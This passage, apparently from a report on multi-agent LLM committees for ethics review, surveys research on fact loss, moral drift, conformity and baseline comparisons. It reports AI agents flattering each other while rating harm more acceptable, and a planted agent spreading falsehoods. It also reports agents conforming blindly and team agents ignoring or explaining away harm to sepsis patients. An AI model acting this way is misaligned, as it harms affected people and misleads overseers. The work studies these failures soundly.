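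A fact that no one mentions in the last round is still in the transcript. If one reviewer writes in the first round that the app collects locations at night and nobody repeats it, a secretary that reads the whole transcript can recover the point. The omission does harm when the secretary sees only the closing statements, or when the agents vote without considering why they disagreed earlier. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared ledger of evidence as one remedy. A committee could keep a numbered list of concerns outside the conversation, link each to a passage in the dossier, and require a reason before an agent removes one.

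Simpler remedies failed. Agents instructed to be stubborn stayed more divided but retained hardly any more facts. On the news stories, a group that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 60% of the critical facts, while a mix of three GPT versions retained 36%. Most of this difference may come from including two models that retain more facts, rather than from diversity, because the three models in the first group averaged 56% when each discussed the stories with copies of itself.

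### The shift towards the greater good

Discussion can also change what a group considers acceptable. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and five open models on dilemmas about harming someone to benefit more people. A utilitarian judges an action by its effect on everyone's total welfare, so rating the harm as highly acceptable counts as a utilitarian answer. Each model rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either alone or after discussing it with one or two copies of itself. The discussions lasted six rounds and aimed at a consensus, after which each agent gave a final rating in private.

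The team fitted this model to the ratings:

logit Pr(Yᵢⱼ ≤ k) = κₖ − β·Groupⱼ + b₀ᵢ + b₁ᵢ·Repⱼ

Yᵢⱼ is the rating of dilemma *i* in repetition *j*, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The threshold κₖ reflects how common ratings up to *k* are. Group is 1 after a discussion and 0 for a model alone. The two *b* terms give each dilemma its own average rating and its own trend over the repetitions. The odds of a rating above any given point are e^β times as high for groups as for a model alone, so a positive β means that groups rate the harm as more acceptable.

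| Comparison with a model alone | β | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, all dilemmas | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Groups, personal dilemmas | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Pairs, personal dilemmas | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Groups of three, personal dilemmas | 0.57 | 1.8 |

In a personal dilemma, someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing one man to his death to save five. In an impersonal dilemma, the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch. The shift occurred only in personal dilemmas, and pairs did not differ significantly from groups of three. All six models shifted, with estimates ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. For GPT-4.1, the effect was significant only in groups of three.

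One published conversation shows how the ratings can climb. In the dilemma they discussed, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands one over. The first agent rated giving up one child at 2, its partner answered with 3, and the next four ratings were 4, 5, 5 and 5. Although the agents were supposed to test each other's arguments, each reply praised the previous one, and neither agent ever argued for a lower rating. They kept adding excuses instead, such as duress and "moral resilience".

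Human groups shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences rather than to weaker respect for moral rules or less reluctance to act. Keshmirian and colleagues gave their models the questionnaire used in that study. Pooled across models, the only significant increase was for actions that served the greater good without breaking a rule, which is similar to the human pattern. Individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when that had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some actions with the worst consequences.

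The shift is better supported than the explanation for it. The paper reports that groups became more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as people close to them, but most of its estimates for individual models are negative on impartiality and positive on willingness to cause harm. The experiment also did not test one model reconsidering its answer six times alone, so some of the shift may come from writing at greater length.

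This matters for ethics review because a clinical trial exposes some people to risk for the benefit of others. If discussion made a committee more tolerant of that trade-off, the committee would protect participants less well than its members would separately. But most research risks are indirect and uncertain, so they are more like the impersonal dilemmas, where discussion had no significant effect. Researchers could test this directly by having agents decide on the same risky protocols before and after a discussion.

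### Drifting towards one end of the scale

Groups do not always become more accepting of harm. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) had groups of six agents rate 90 statements about how far people should go to benefit others. After four rounds, the groups' average ratings often differed from the ratings the same models gave alone. Many groups moved towards one end of the scale, as if the agents had strengthened each other's first reaction. A model that initially rejects harming one person to help many would reject it more firmly in a group, the opposite of what Keshmirian and colleagues found. The direction of the shift therefore probably depends on the model and the question, and a developer can't predict it by testing one agent.

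Discussion also did not remove the effect of wording. The team reversed each statement along with the answer scale, so a consistent agent would give the same score. For example, one statement approves of painful experiments that guarantee a painkiller for millions, and its reversed version approves of letting those millions suffer rather than doing the experiments. For most models, scores on harm changed considerably, sometimes crossing neutral, and groups were about as inconsistent as single models. The experiments used small models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

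Groups of five different models drifted in a similar way in a study of self-driving cars with failed brakes. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had the models choose whom the car should spare in 1,000 cases, first in private and then after up to five rounds of debate. All five models agreed in 36.4% of cases before the debate and in 94.7% after it. The team compared their choices with those of millions of people in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey. For each attribute, such as species or age, the team calculated how much it changed the chance of being spared, and how far the models' figure was from the human one. The average distance rose from 0.209 for the private votes to 0.315 for the group decisions.

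Todorov and colleagues attribute the change to debate, which they think reduced graded preferences to simple rules such as always saving humans. Part of the change would occur without debate, because majority voting makes a moderate preference look stronger. If five voters each independently spare the humans in 80% of cases, their majority spares them in 94%. Taking the majority of the private votes would have shown how much debate added. The popular preference is also a questionable standard for ethics, since human groups might have changed their minds after a discussion too.

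### Group verdicts on everyday conflicts

The Reddit posts in the DelibTrace study are closer to ordinary moral advice. The study deliberately gave agents different facts and opposing answers, but the majority at the end often matched the answer the same model gave after reading the whole post by itself. In the ethics cases, the two matched 66% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and on which statements each agent could read. Much of the final agreement may therefore reflect the answer the model would have given without discussion.

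Wan and colleagues also ran discussions on clear-cut posts, where human readers almost all agreed and a single model had given the same answer. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. The test was hard for them because the agents started with partial information and assigned answers. The groups also could not improve on the single model, since it had judged every selected post correctly. Including posts that the single model got wrong would show whether groups correct about as many verdicts as they change from right to wrong.

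Verdicts also vary without any discussion. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short medical dilemmas, three times each, and required a yes or no answer to a proposed action.

| Model | Answered yes | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.4% | 100% |
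| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 100% |

Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79.0% of comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. Only Llama-3-8B, by far the smallest of the five models, had a significantly different rate of yes answers from the others. Two models with equal rates may still approve different cases. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, so the answers depended on assumptions about circumstances that a real committee would look up.

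The study provides a useful baseline for experiments on discussion. DeepSeek-R1 gave contradictory answers on 15% of the cases, even at a temperature of zero. If a committee of DeepSeek-R1 agents reached a different verdict from a single DeepSeek-R1 reviewer on one case in ten, running the single reviewer again might have changed as many verdicts. Because the study has no reference answers, it can't show whether a consistent model is also correct.

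### Giving way to the majority

An agent may change its answer because it has heard a better argument or because it is outnumbered. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) call the second pattern blind conformity, in which a minority abandons its own reasoning to side with the majority. One common remedy is to share only the statements in which an agent reports high confidence. Wu and colleagues warn that this can make conformity worse, because models are often confident when they are wrong. Their system learns which other agents each agent should read in each round. They developed it on mathematics and factual questions, where a program can reward correct answers, but ethics review provides no such signal.

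Models differ greatly in how often they cite agreement with their peers as the reason for an answer. In the MAEBE experiments, Erisken and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons agents gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku cited peer agreement in 62.8% of the relevant responses, GPT-4o mini in 24.8% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in 0.2%. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. The researchers had also adjusted the prompt until most groups reached a single answer, which encouraged some of the agreement they measured.

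Agents still appealed to peer agreement when they could communicate only through a supervisor, which relayed the others' views and tried to bring them to one answer. When the researchers told the supervisor to talk agents out of their first answers, these appeals rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. The agents almost never said they were deferring to the supervisor itself. A secretary that summarises a committee's views has similar power, since it can make a position look more popular than it is.

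Conformity can also keep a false statement from being corrected. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a plausible falsehood about a news story and had it argue against the rest of the group. The falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs when all the agents could read each other's statements. Yet GPT-4.1, the model behind every agent, recognised all the falsehoods when it had the full article. An agent acting as a legal expert could mislead an ethics committee in the same way by inventing a regulation, especially if the other agents leave legal matters to it. Asking every agent to check disputed claims against the documents would be a better safeguard than asking whether it finds the expert convincing.

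Some developers add an agent whose job is to disagree. In tests by Li and colleagues, one dissenter among four GPT-4.1 agents raised accuracy on three hidden-profile tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because the dissenter disrupted agents that were already exchanging facts well. An ethics committee would have to test a dissenter with the model it uses. Saving each reviewer's list of concerns before the discussion is less risky, and it keeps a concern visible even if the reviewer who raised it later gives in.

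### Problems that nobody takes on

A group can also overlook a problem because each member leaves it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that teams of well-behaved AI agents can act less safely than one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using Claude models on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks.

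In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the team version, an agent acting as project manager divided the work among eight programmer agents. Programs by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for the two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's ability and its result on one task therefore don't predict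 how it will behave in a team on another task.

Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Agents that noticed a problem outside their part of the work sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much each change to the team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, and how much of the gain remained after adjusting for testing, discovery and repair.

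| Change from the ordinary team | Gain | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The adjustment removes most of the difference between a single agent and a team, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused that difference. The specification works differently. It probably led agents to make more cautious choices in their own parts, but it did not make them test more. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the model that read the transcripts knew how each program had performed. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

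The most reliable remedy was to combine a written specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change any part of the program. A safety lead alone helped with most models. The group chat partially helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task but was otherwise unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

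An ethics committee with narrow roles seems open to the same failure. A legal expert may notice that a genetic study offers families no psychological support and assume that the medical expert will raise it. The committee can reduce the risk by making one reviewer responsible for the entire dossier and letting them add concerns that fall between the roles. That reviewer would do the same work as a single reviewer, but would also have the specialists' lists. The benefit may be smaller for committees than for programmers, because reviewers all read the same documents while programmers build separate parts and face a stronger version of the problem.

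The consulting tasks are the closest to ethics review. Teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with questionable projects such as predatory lending or evading sanctions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the whole team raised the score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents even before these changes.

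## A fair comparison with a single reviewer

A committee-style system usually has more detailed instructions than a single reviewer, reads the dossier more often, takes several viewpoints and discusses what it finds. If it identifies more issues, any of these differences could be the reason. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI panels that give second opinions on medical cases, argues that a rigorous evaluation should separate the effects of extra sampling, varied roles, aggregation and interaction. Mirror's comparison did not separate them, and its baselines also ran on different models.

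### A ladder of baselines

To separate these effects, a developer can have the same model review the same dossier in six ways.

| Review | What it adds to the row above | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | Nothing (starting point) | Nothing |
| One prompt with the committee's checklist | The topics to examine | Specific questions help |
| One prompt that takes every role in turn | Viewpoints, within one answer | Viewpoints help without separate agents |
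| Repeated single reviews, pooled | More attempts | More computation helps |
| Separate role reviews, pooled | A different role for each attempt | Dividing the work among roles helps |
| Role reviews with discussion | Replies to other reviewers | Discussion helps |

For the sleep study, the plain prompt might ask only for the ethical problems in the protocol. The checklist would add topics such as pressure on participants and data protection. The prompt with every role would tell one model to write as a lawyer, then as a physician, then as a lay member. Unlike separate agents, which each start afresh, this model can build on its earlier passages, but it can also carry a misreading from the lawyer's passage into the physician's.

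The repeated reviews should use the single prompt that worked best. Otherwise, the committee also has the advantage of better instructions. The pooled versions need the same secretary, and all six versions need the same limit on the number of concerns, because a longer list tends to cover more issues however the system produced it. Each version must also run several times on each dossier to show how much the results vary by chance.

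An ablation removes one part from the complete system, while the ladder adds parts in sequence. The two methods can give different results when parts duplicate each other. If either the roles or the discussion alone would reveal the pressure on the students, removing just one changes nothing, so neither might seem to matter in an ablation, even though removing both would lose the issue. The ladder would attribute the whole improvement to the roles, because it adds them first.

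### Matching the budget

Discussion needs much more computation than a single review, because each agent rereads the dossier and its colleagues' statements in every round. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for fair comparisons of this kind, a formula gives the number of single reviews that would use as many tokens as one discussion:

k = nT + (T − 1)n(n − 1)r

Here *n* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds including the first separate answers, and *r* is the share of a single review's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Suppose six reviewers read a 20,000-token dossier, write 1,000 tokens each and then revise their reviews twice. Then *r* is 1/21 and *k* is about 21, so the fair comparison is with 21 single reviews rather than six. For a 1,000-token dilemma, *r* is one half and *k* is 48, because most of the tokens then come from reading colleagues'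 statements.

Equal token counts don't guarantee equal prices or waiting times. Separate reviews can run at the same time, while each round of a discussion can start only after the previous one ends. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends recording tokens, money, time, samples and tool use separately, and choosing which of them to match before looking at the results.

The committee and the baseline often don't need to use exactly the same amount of compute. If a baseline that uses less does as well as the committee, the committee's extra compute hasn't improved the result. But to show that discussion helps, the committee has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much compute. For open-ended answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline in which one further call to the model reads all the separate answers and selects from or merges them. In ethics review, the equivalent is a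 secretary who does the same with separate reviews.

### MALEA and other tests on ethical issues

The most direct comparison is in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which tested MALEA, a system of four agents. MALEA reads a description of planned software and drafts ethics requirements, such as a rule that users must be able to opt out of data collection. A requirements engineer agent writes the draft, and a quality inspector checks, among other things, that each requirement is unambiguous and covers a single point. An ethics advocate then criticises the draft until it approves the draft or has responded twice, and a documentation agent prints the result.

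The baseline was one prompt to the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the same list of topics under transparency, fairness and data, so it corresponds to the checklist prompt on the ladder. The reference lists came from 30-to-40-minute interviews with one researcher for each system. The two systems were an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and a detector of fake reviews in Arabic.

| | Single prompt | MALEA |
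|---|---|---|
| Expert requirements covered, sign language app | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Expert requirements covered, fake review detector | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Expert requirements covered, both systems | 14 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Requirements produced | 45 | 53 |
| Relevant additions found by neither the expert nor the other method | 5 | 16 |

Coverage was therefore the same, at 67%. The paper's conclusion instead reports 81% for MALEA and 75% for the single prompt. Those figures count every generated requirement that matched the expert's list, even when several matched the same item, so repetition raises the score. MALEA had 30 such matches and missed seven items, which gives 30/37, or 81%.

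MALEA's advantage came from additions such as an incident response plan, bias checks and features for people with different cognitive and sensory abilities. Its requirements were also more specific. The single prompt produced a general requirement for encryption, while MALEA named the standards and set a 72-hour deadline for answering appeals. Such details make a requirement easier to test, but a precise number can also make an arbitrary choice seem better justified than it is. MALEA left marked placeholders for some of the values it lacked, although its instructions did not specify when to do so.

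Neither method included the requirement that everyone who contributes data to the sign language app should sign a consent form. MALEA also left out a requirement that the single prompt produced, that users should know their videos go to the cloud for processing. Yamani and colleagues report only one run of each method per system, so a difference of one requirement in either direction means little. When they repeated the single prompt, the output no longer mentioned that the training videos should include women wearing hijabs and niqabs. This is a reliability problem, but it also means that pooling several single-prompt runs could have produced additional requirements. The study didn't test that, so it is unclear whether the 16 additions came from the advocate's criticism or from more attempts.

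*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) compares the risks of AI applications listed by a network of agents, a single expert prompt, and an ordinary group of agents. Of the risks that human practitioners had named, 108 (44%) matched any risk from the AI systems, and the evaluation used only those. It can therefore compare the quality of the risks the systems raised, but it gives little information about the majority that they all missed.

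Human raters also found that AI teams can write less ethical consulting proposals than a single agent. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), crowdworkers rated 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or one agent had written them. This result doesn't show that teams find fewer ethical issues, because an agent can recognise a problem and still help a client with it.

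### Five sceptics against one

Research on criticism of scientific papers has tested issue identification on a larger scale. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) presents a system that looks for limitations that a paper's authors have not acknowledged. Five sceptic agents separately examine the paper's scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each raises a concern and supports it with a quotation from the paper, an advocate agent answers for the authors, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the concern. A moderator decides whether the concern is valid and can ask for up to two narrower concerns that follow from it. Finally, in a single call, the model assesses each surviving concern from all five perspectives and can correct its category, lower its severity or reject it.

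The single sceptic was the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. It used one prompt that covered all five categories, included an instruction to think step by step and allowed up to ten concerns. Both methods reviewed 100 papers. The reference list combined weaknesses that peer reviewers reported with criticisms from later papers. A language model judged which concerns matched the list.

| | Single sceptic | Tree-of-Concerns |
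|---|---|---|
| Coverage by the first ten concerns | 32.6% | 36.1% |
| Precision | 22.5% | 40.3% |
| Validity, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Calls to the model per paper | 1 | about 45 |
| Cost per paper | $0.08 | $2.40 |
| Time per paper | 45 seconds | 10 minutes |

The committee found slightly more of the known limitations than the single reviewer did (coverage, 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points), and its concerns were much more likely to match a known limitation (precision, 8.4 to 27.2 points). A doctoral student, an undergraduate, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 rated each concern's validity without knowing which system had written it. They also rated the committee's concerns as more specific and less often already acknowledged by the authors.

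The paper concludes that the gains come from the system's design rather than its larger budget, because otherwise the single sceptic would already have matched it. This doesn't follow, because the single sceptic had only a thirtieth of the budget and the comparison cannot show how well it would have done with the full amount. The experiment didn't test pooling thirty reviews, which might have raised coverage, or adding one call to check the sceptic's ten concerns against the paper it reviewed, which might have raised precision.

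Pooling the two lists of concerns might have helped. In the paper's analysis of overlap, Tree-of-Concerns found 22 reference limitations and the single sceptic found 18, with only ten in common, so together they found 30. Adding the sceptic's eight-cent review to the committee's list would therefore have increased the number of reference limitations found by more than a third, but it would also have added false concerns.

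The ablations are less informative than they appear because they also reduce the number of concerns the system can raise. When one generalist sceptic replaced the five specialists, with the debate still in place, coverage fell to 7.6%. The paper attributes this to the loss of specialisation, but one branch of the system can produce at most three concerns, while five branches can produce fifteen. The generalist scored the same whether the judge considered its first five or first ten concerns, which suggests that it had no more to add. The tests that removed a single specialist have the same flaw. Coverage fell by 7.6 points without the methods sceptic and by 1.8 without the fairness sceptic, but a fair test would have let the remaining four specialists raise more concerns to compensate.

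Spending more did not always improve the results. DIAGPaper, the system with reviewer and author agents, cost $2.10 per paper when the researchers adapted it to the same task, and it covered 14.5% of the limitations, less than half as many as the single sceptic. Letting Tree-of-Concerns add another level of more specific concerns raised its coverage by 1.3 points but reduced its precision from 40.3% to 22.1%. All methods read only 12,000 characters of each paper, roughly the first few pages if the text was cut at the end, whereas an ethics committee needs to read the whole dossier, including the consent form at the back.

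### Fewer comments after a discussion

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system whose reviewers do answer each other. Six agents with academic and industry roles each make up to three comments on a paper. They then judge all of each other's comments, and the system drops any that at least three of the other five agents oppose. The agents revise or withdraw their remaining comments, the group takes a weighted vote, and a chair turns the approved comments into three to six recommendations.

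The committee and the single reviewer both ran on GLM-5.2. The researchers had two AI writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, revise 40 papers after each kind of review, and judges compared the revised papers. The researchers did not count the issues found. The table shows how often three language models preferred each version for overall quality, with ties making up the remainder.

| Judge | ARIS: single reviewer | ARIS: committee | PaperOrchestra: single reviewer | PaperOrchestra: committee |
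|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 55.0% |

The committee won two of the six comparisons, lost three and tied one. One doctoral researcher and two graduate students also compared versions of six papers. With ARIS, they preferred the committee's version in 14 of 18 judgements, whereas none of the three language models had favoured it there. The human judges' preference is weak evidence, however, because they hardly agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.087).

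The clearest difference was that the committee made about four recommendations per paper, while the single reviewer made 15 to 18 comments. The discussion did not cause this difference, since the system still made only about 4.5 recommendations without it, presumably because each agent's allowance and the chair's instructions kept the list short. Removing the discussion usually made the revised papers worse, but the size of the effect depended on the writing system. The agents could also search for papers, patents and code, and no ablation removed the search.

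A short list of problems that leads to good revisions is useful to an ethics committee, but its coverage may still be low. If the professor's protocol has twelve problems and the review mentions four, the revised protocol may read much better and still expose the students to the other eight.

### Why a vote can do as well as a debate

The repeated reviews on the ladder matter because much of a committee's apparent advantage can come from having several attempts. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated this effect from the effect of debate on seven sets of questions about mathematics, medicine, logic and other subjects. Five copies of a model answered separately, and the researchers recorded the majority answer before letting the copies debate. The table shows average accuracy.

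| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The debate figures are for groups in which every agent could read all the others' answers. A vote on the original answers (second row) did better than debate and took less computation. Without that row, the comparison would have suggested only that debate improved the results.

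Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An agent gives each possible answer some weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent it has seen choose it. Suppose the total weight is *S*, the correct answer has share *p*, and the agent reads *m* answers. If the agents it reads are on average as likely as it is to be right, it can expect *mp* of those answers to be correct. The expected new share of the correct answer is then

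(Sp + mp) / (S + m) = p

The expected share therefore stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A single debate may move an agent towards or away from the truth, but the average over many debates doesn't change. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy before voting stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

A vote, by contrast, magnifies a small advantage. If each agent chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, most agents are wrong, but the right answer is still the most likely to win. With enough independent voters, it almost always does. Debate makes the answers less independent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if agents copy each other, the accuracy of their vote falls towards that of a single answer.

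The main assumption is that an agent counts its colleagues' answers and ignores their reasons. If correct arguments persuade more often than incorrect ones, debate will improve the average. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%. A real committee can't do this because it doesn't know which answers are correct. When Choi and colleagues instead made agents more likely to keep or adopt the majority's answer, accuracy was about 75% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

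The result transfers only partly to lists of ethical issues. An ethics reviewer doesn't choose from a fixed set of answers. A majority vote would also drop issues that few reviewers notice, so the equivalent of the simple vote is pooling the reviewers' lists. Discussion could also raise an issue that was on nobody's list, for example when one reviewer's remark about location data makes another think of the students' partners. The model can't represent this, because its agents only redistribute weight among answers that are already possible.

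Choi and colleagues included one open-ended task, summarising news articles. The best agent's score hardly changed over three rounds of debate, but the score measured word overlap with a reference summary, which is weak evidence of whether a list contains the important issues. They also gave the agents different professional roles. Without roles, two rounds of debate beat Qwen's vote on medical questions by 80.5% to 79.4%. With roles, debate led by slightly more, 84.2% to 82.4%. Roles and discussion may therefore work better together on some tasks, which is a reason to test them both separately and in combination.

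Pooling keeps more variety than discussion in at least one setting. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three small models forecast the effects of 20 events on inflation. They used significantly fewer different words in their arguments under all three forms of debate than when they worked alone. Different words do not always mean different ideas, but a committee looking for issues should be cautious about making its members sound alike before collecting their lists.

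### Tests with equal budgets

Several comparisons from 2026 control the amount of computation more carefully, although they use questions with known answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams using Qwen3, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. They argue that a message between agents can at best preserve the information its sender had, and often loses some. But the margin was small. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates an average difference of 0.7 percentage points from Tran and Kiela's tables, with the teams ahead in 32 of 96 comparisons.

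Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single answer, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was several answers from a single model. Against baselines with several answers or a matched budget, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate and did not beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were designed to audit claims about multi-agent systems, so these figures describe a sceptical selection, not the whole field.

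The same paper includes a new experiment with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on difficult multiple-choice questions. Three rounds of debate reached 56.7% accuracy with an average of 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers reached 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A reader who trusts unanimous answers would therefore be misled much more often after a debate.

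Teams did better in some studies. One of the nine, by Wunderlich and colleagues, found an average advantage of two percentage points at comparable cost. Another, by Ke and colleagues, reported a gain of 8.9 points over its own baselines, but a later audit found the same method 2.4 points behind. In medicine, *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes mixed results against strong single models, although choosing answers by peer review improved accuracy on one set of exam questions.

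Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested the agents on a hidden profile, in which each agent saw only part of the evidence for a decision. Debate led to the correct choice in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote of 30 separate answers that used nearly the same amount of compute. Both did worse than random guessing among the four options, which would be right 25% of the time. A single call with all the evidence was right in 92.5% of cases and used 777 tokens. This is another reason to give every reviewer the whole dossier.

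### What stronger models leave to gain

The better a single reviewer is, the less a committee can add. If the reviewer already finds 80% of the real issues, a committee can raise coverage by at most 20 points. Discussion could also spoil more correct judgements. Suppose that each round corrects a fraction *a* of the agents' wrong answers and spoils a fraction *b* of their right ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, their accuracy moves towards a/(a + b). If *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%, that limit is 67%, so discussion helps agents that start at 50% accuracy but harms those that start at 80%. A stronger model may also be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which would raise the limit.

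The studies used models from very different generations. Yamani and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, and the small Qwen and Llama models in the voting experiments are equally old. With Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, both from 2026, committees had a small advantage in coverage in one study and mixed results in the other. CAMP, the medical diagnosis system, also gained much less on GPT-5.4 than on the smallest model tested. These studies differ in too many ways to establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect that the gains measured on older models will carry over to newer ones.

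The choice of model can matter more than the committee. Tree-of-Concerns covered 36.1% of the limitations with Opus 4.6, but 30.5% with GPT-4o and 31.1% with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A single Opus 4.6 reviewer covered 32.6%, more than either of the last two committees, but its precision was lower, at 22.5% compared with about 30%. An ethics office with $2.40 to spend on a dossier could buy one review by such a committee, about thirty reviews by a single sceptic, or fewer reviews by a more expensive model. No study has compared these options on ethical issues.

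## Deciding whether an ethical issue was found or missed

To compare these options, an ethics office needs to know which issues a dossier contains. Coverage and precision are easy to calculate from a reference list, but experts who review the same study separately write different reference lists. MALEA's lists, for example, came from interviews with one researcher per system, and another researcher might have named other requirements.

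### How far human committees differ

A study that runs at many hospitals often needs approval from many boards, which shows how differently boards treat the same protocol. In *Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard, Observational, Pediatric Research*, Mansbach, Acholonu and colleagues (2007) followed 34 submissions of a study that observed children in emergency departments. Boards approved 13 without changes, approved 18 with conditions and deferred three, although 91% of the boards considered the risk minimal. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) needed approval for a study at 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

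Newer studies found similar variation in Europe. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) traced an observational study of brain injury through 66 centres in 18 countries. Boards in France and Hungary classified it as interventional, and those in 14 other countries as observational. No board rejected it, but approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British centre. Some of this variation comes from national law. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) counted 61 studies of variation between committees, and several studies in the review found that boards interpreted the same guidelines differently.

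Verdicts and delays don't show which issues each committee noticed. The Health Research Authority, which oversees 67 committees in England, has compared what committees notice by sending the same real application to many of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections and discussed 130 themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, and the minutes did not make clear why. In a second exercise, on sleep boxes for babies who share their parents' bed, 20 committees raised 87 themes, 14 of which came up in at least half of the meetings.

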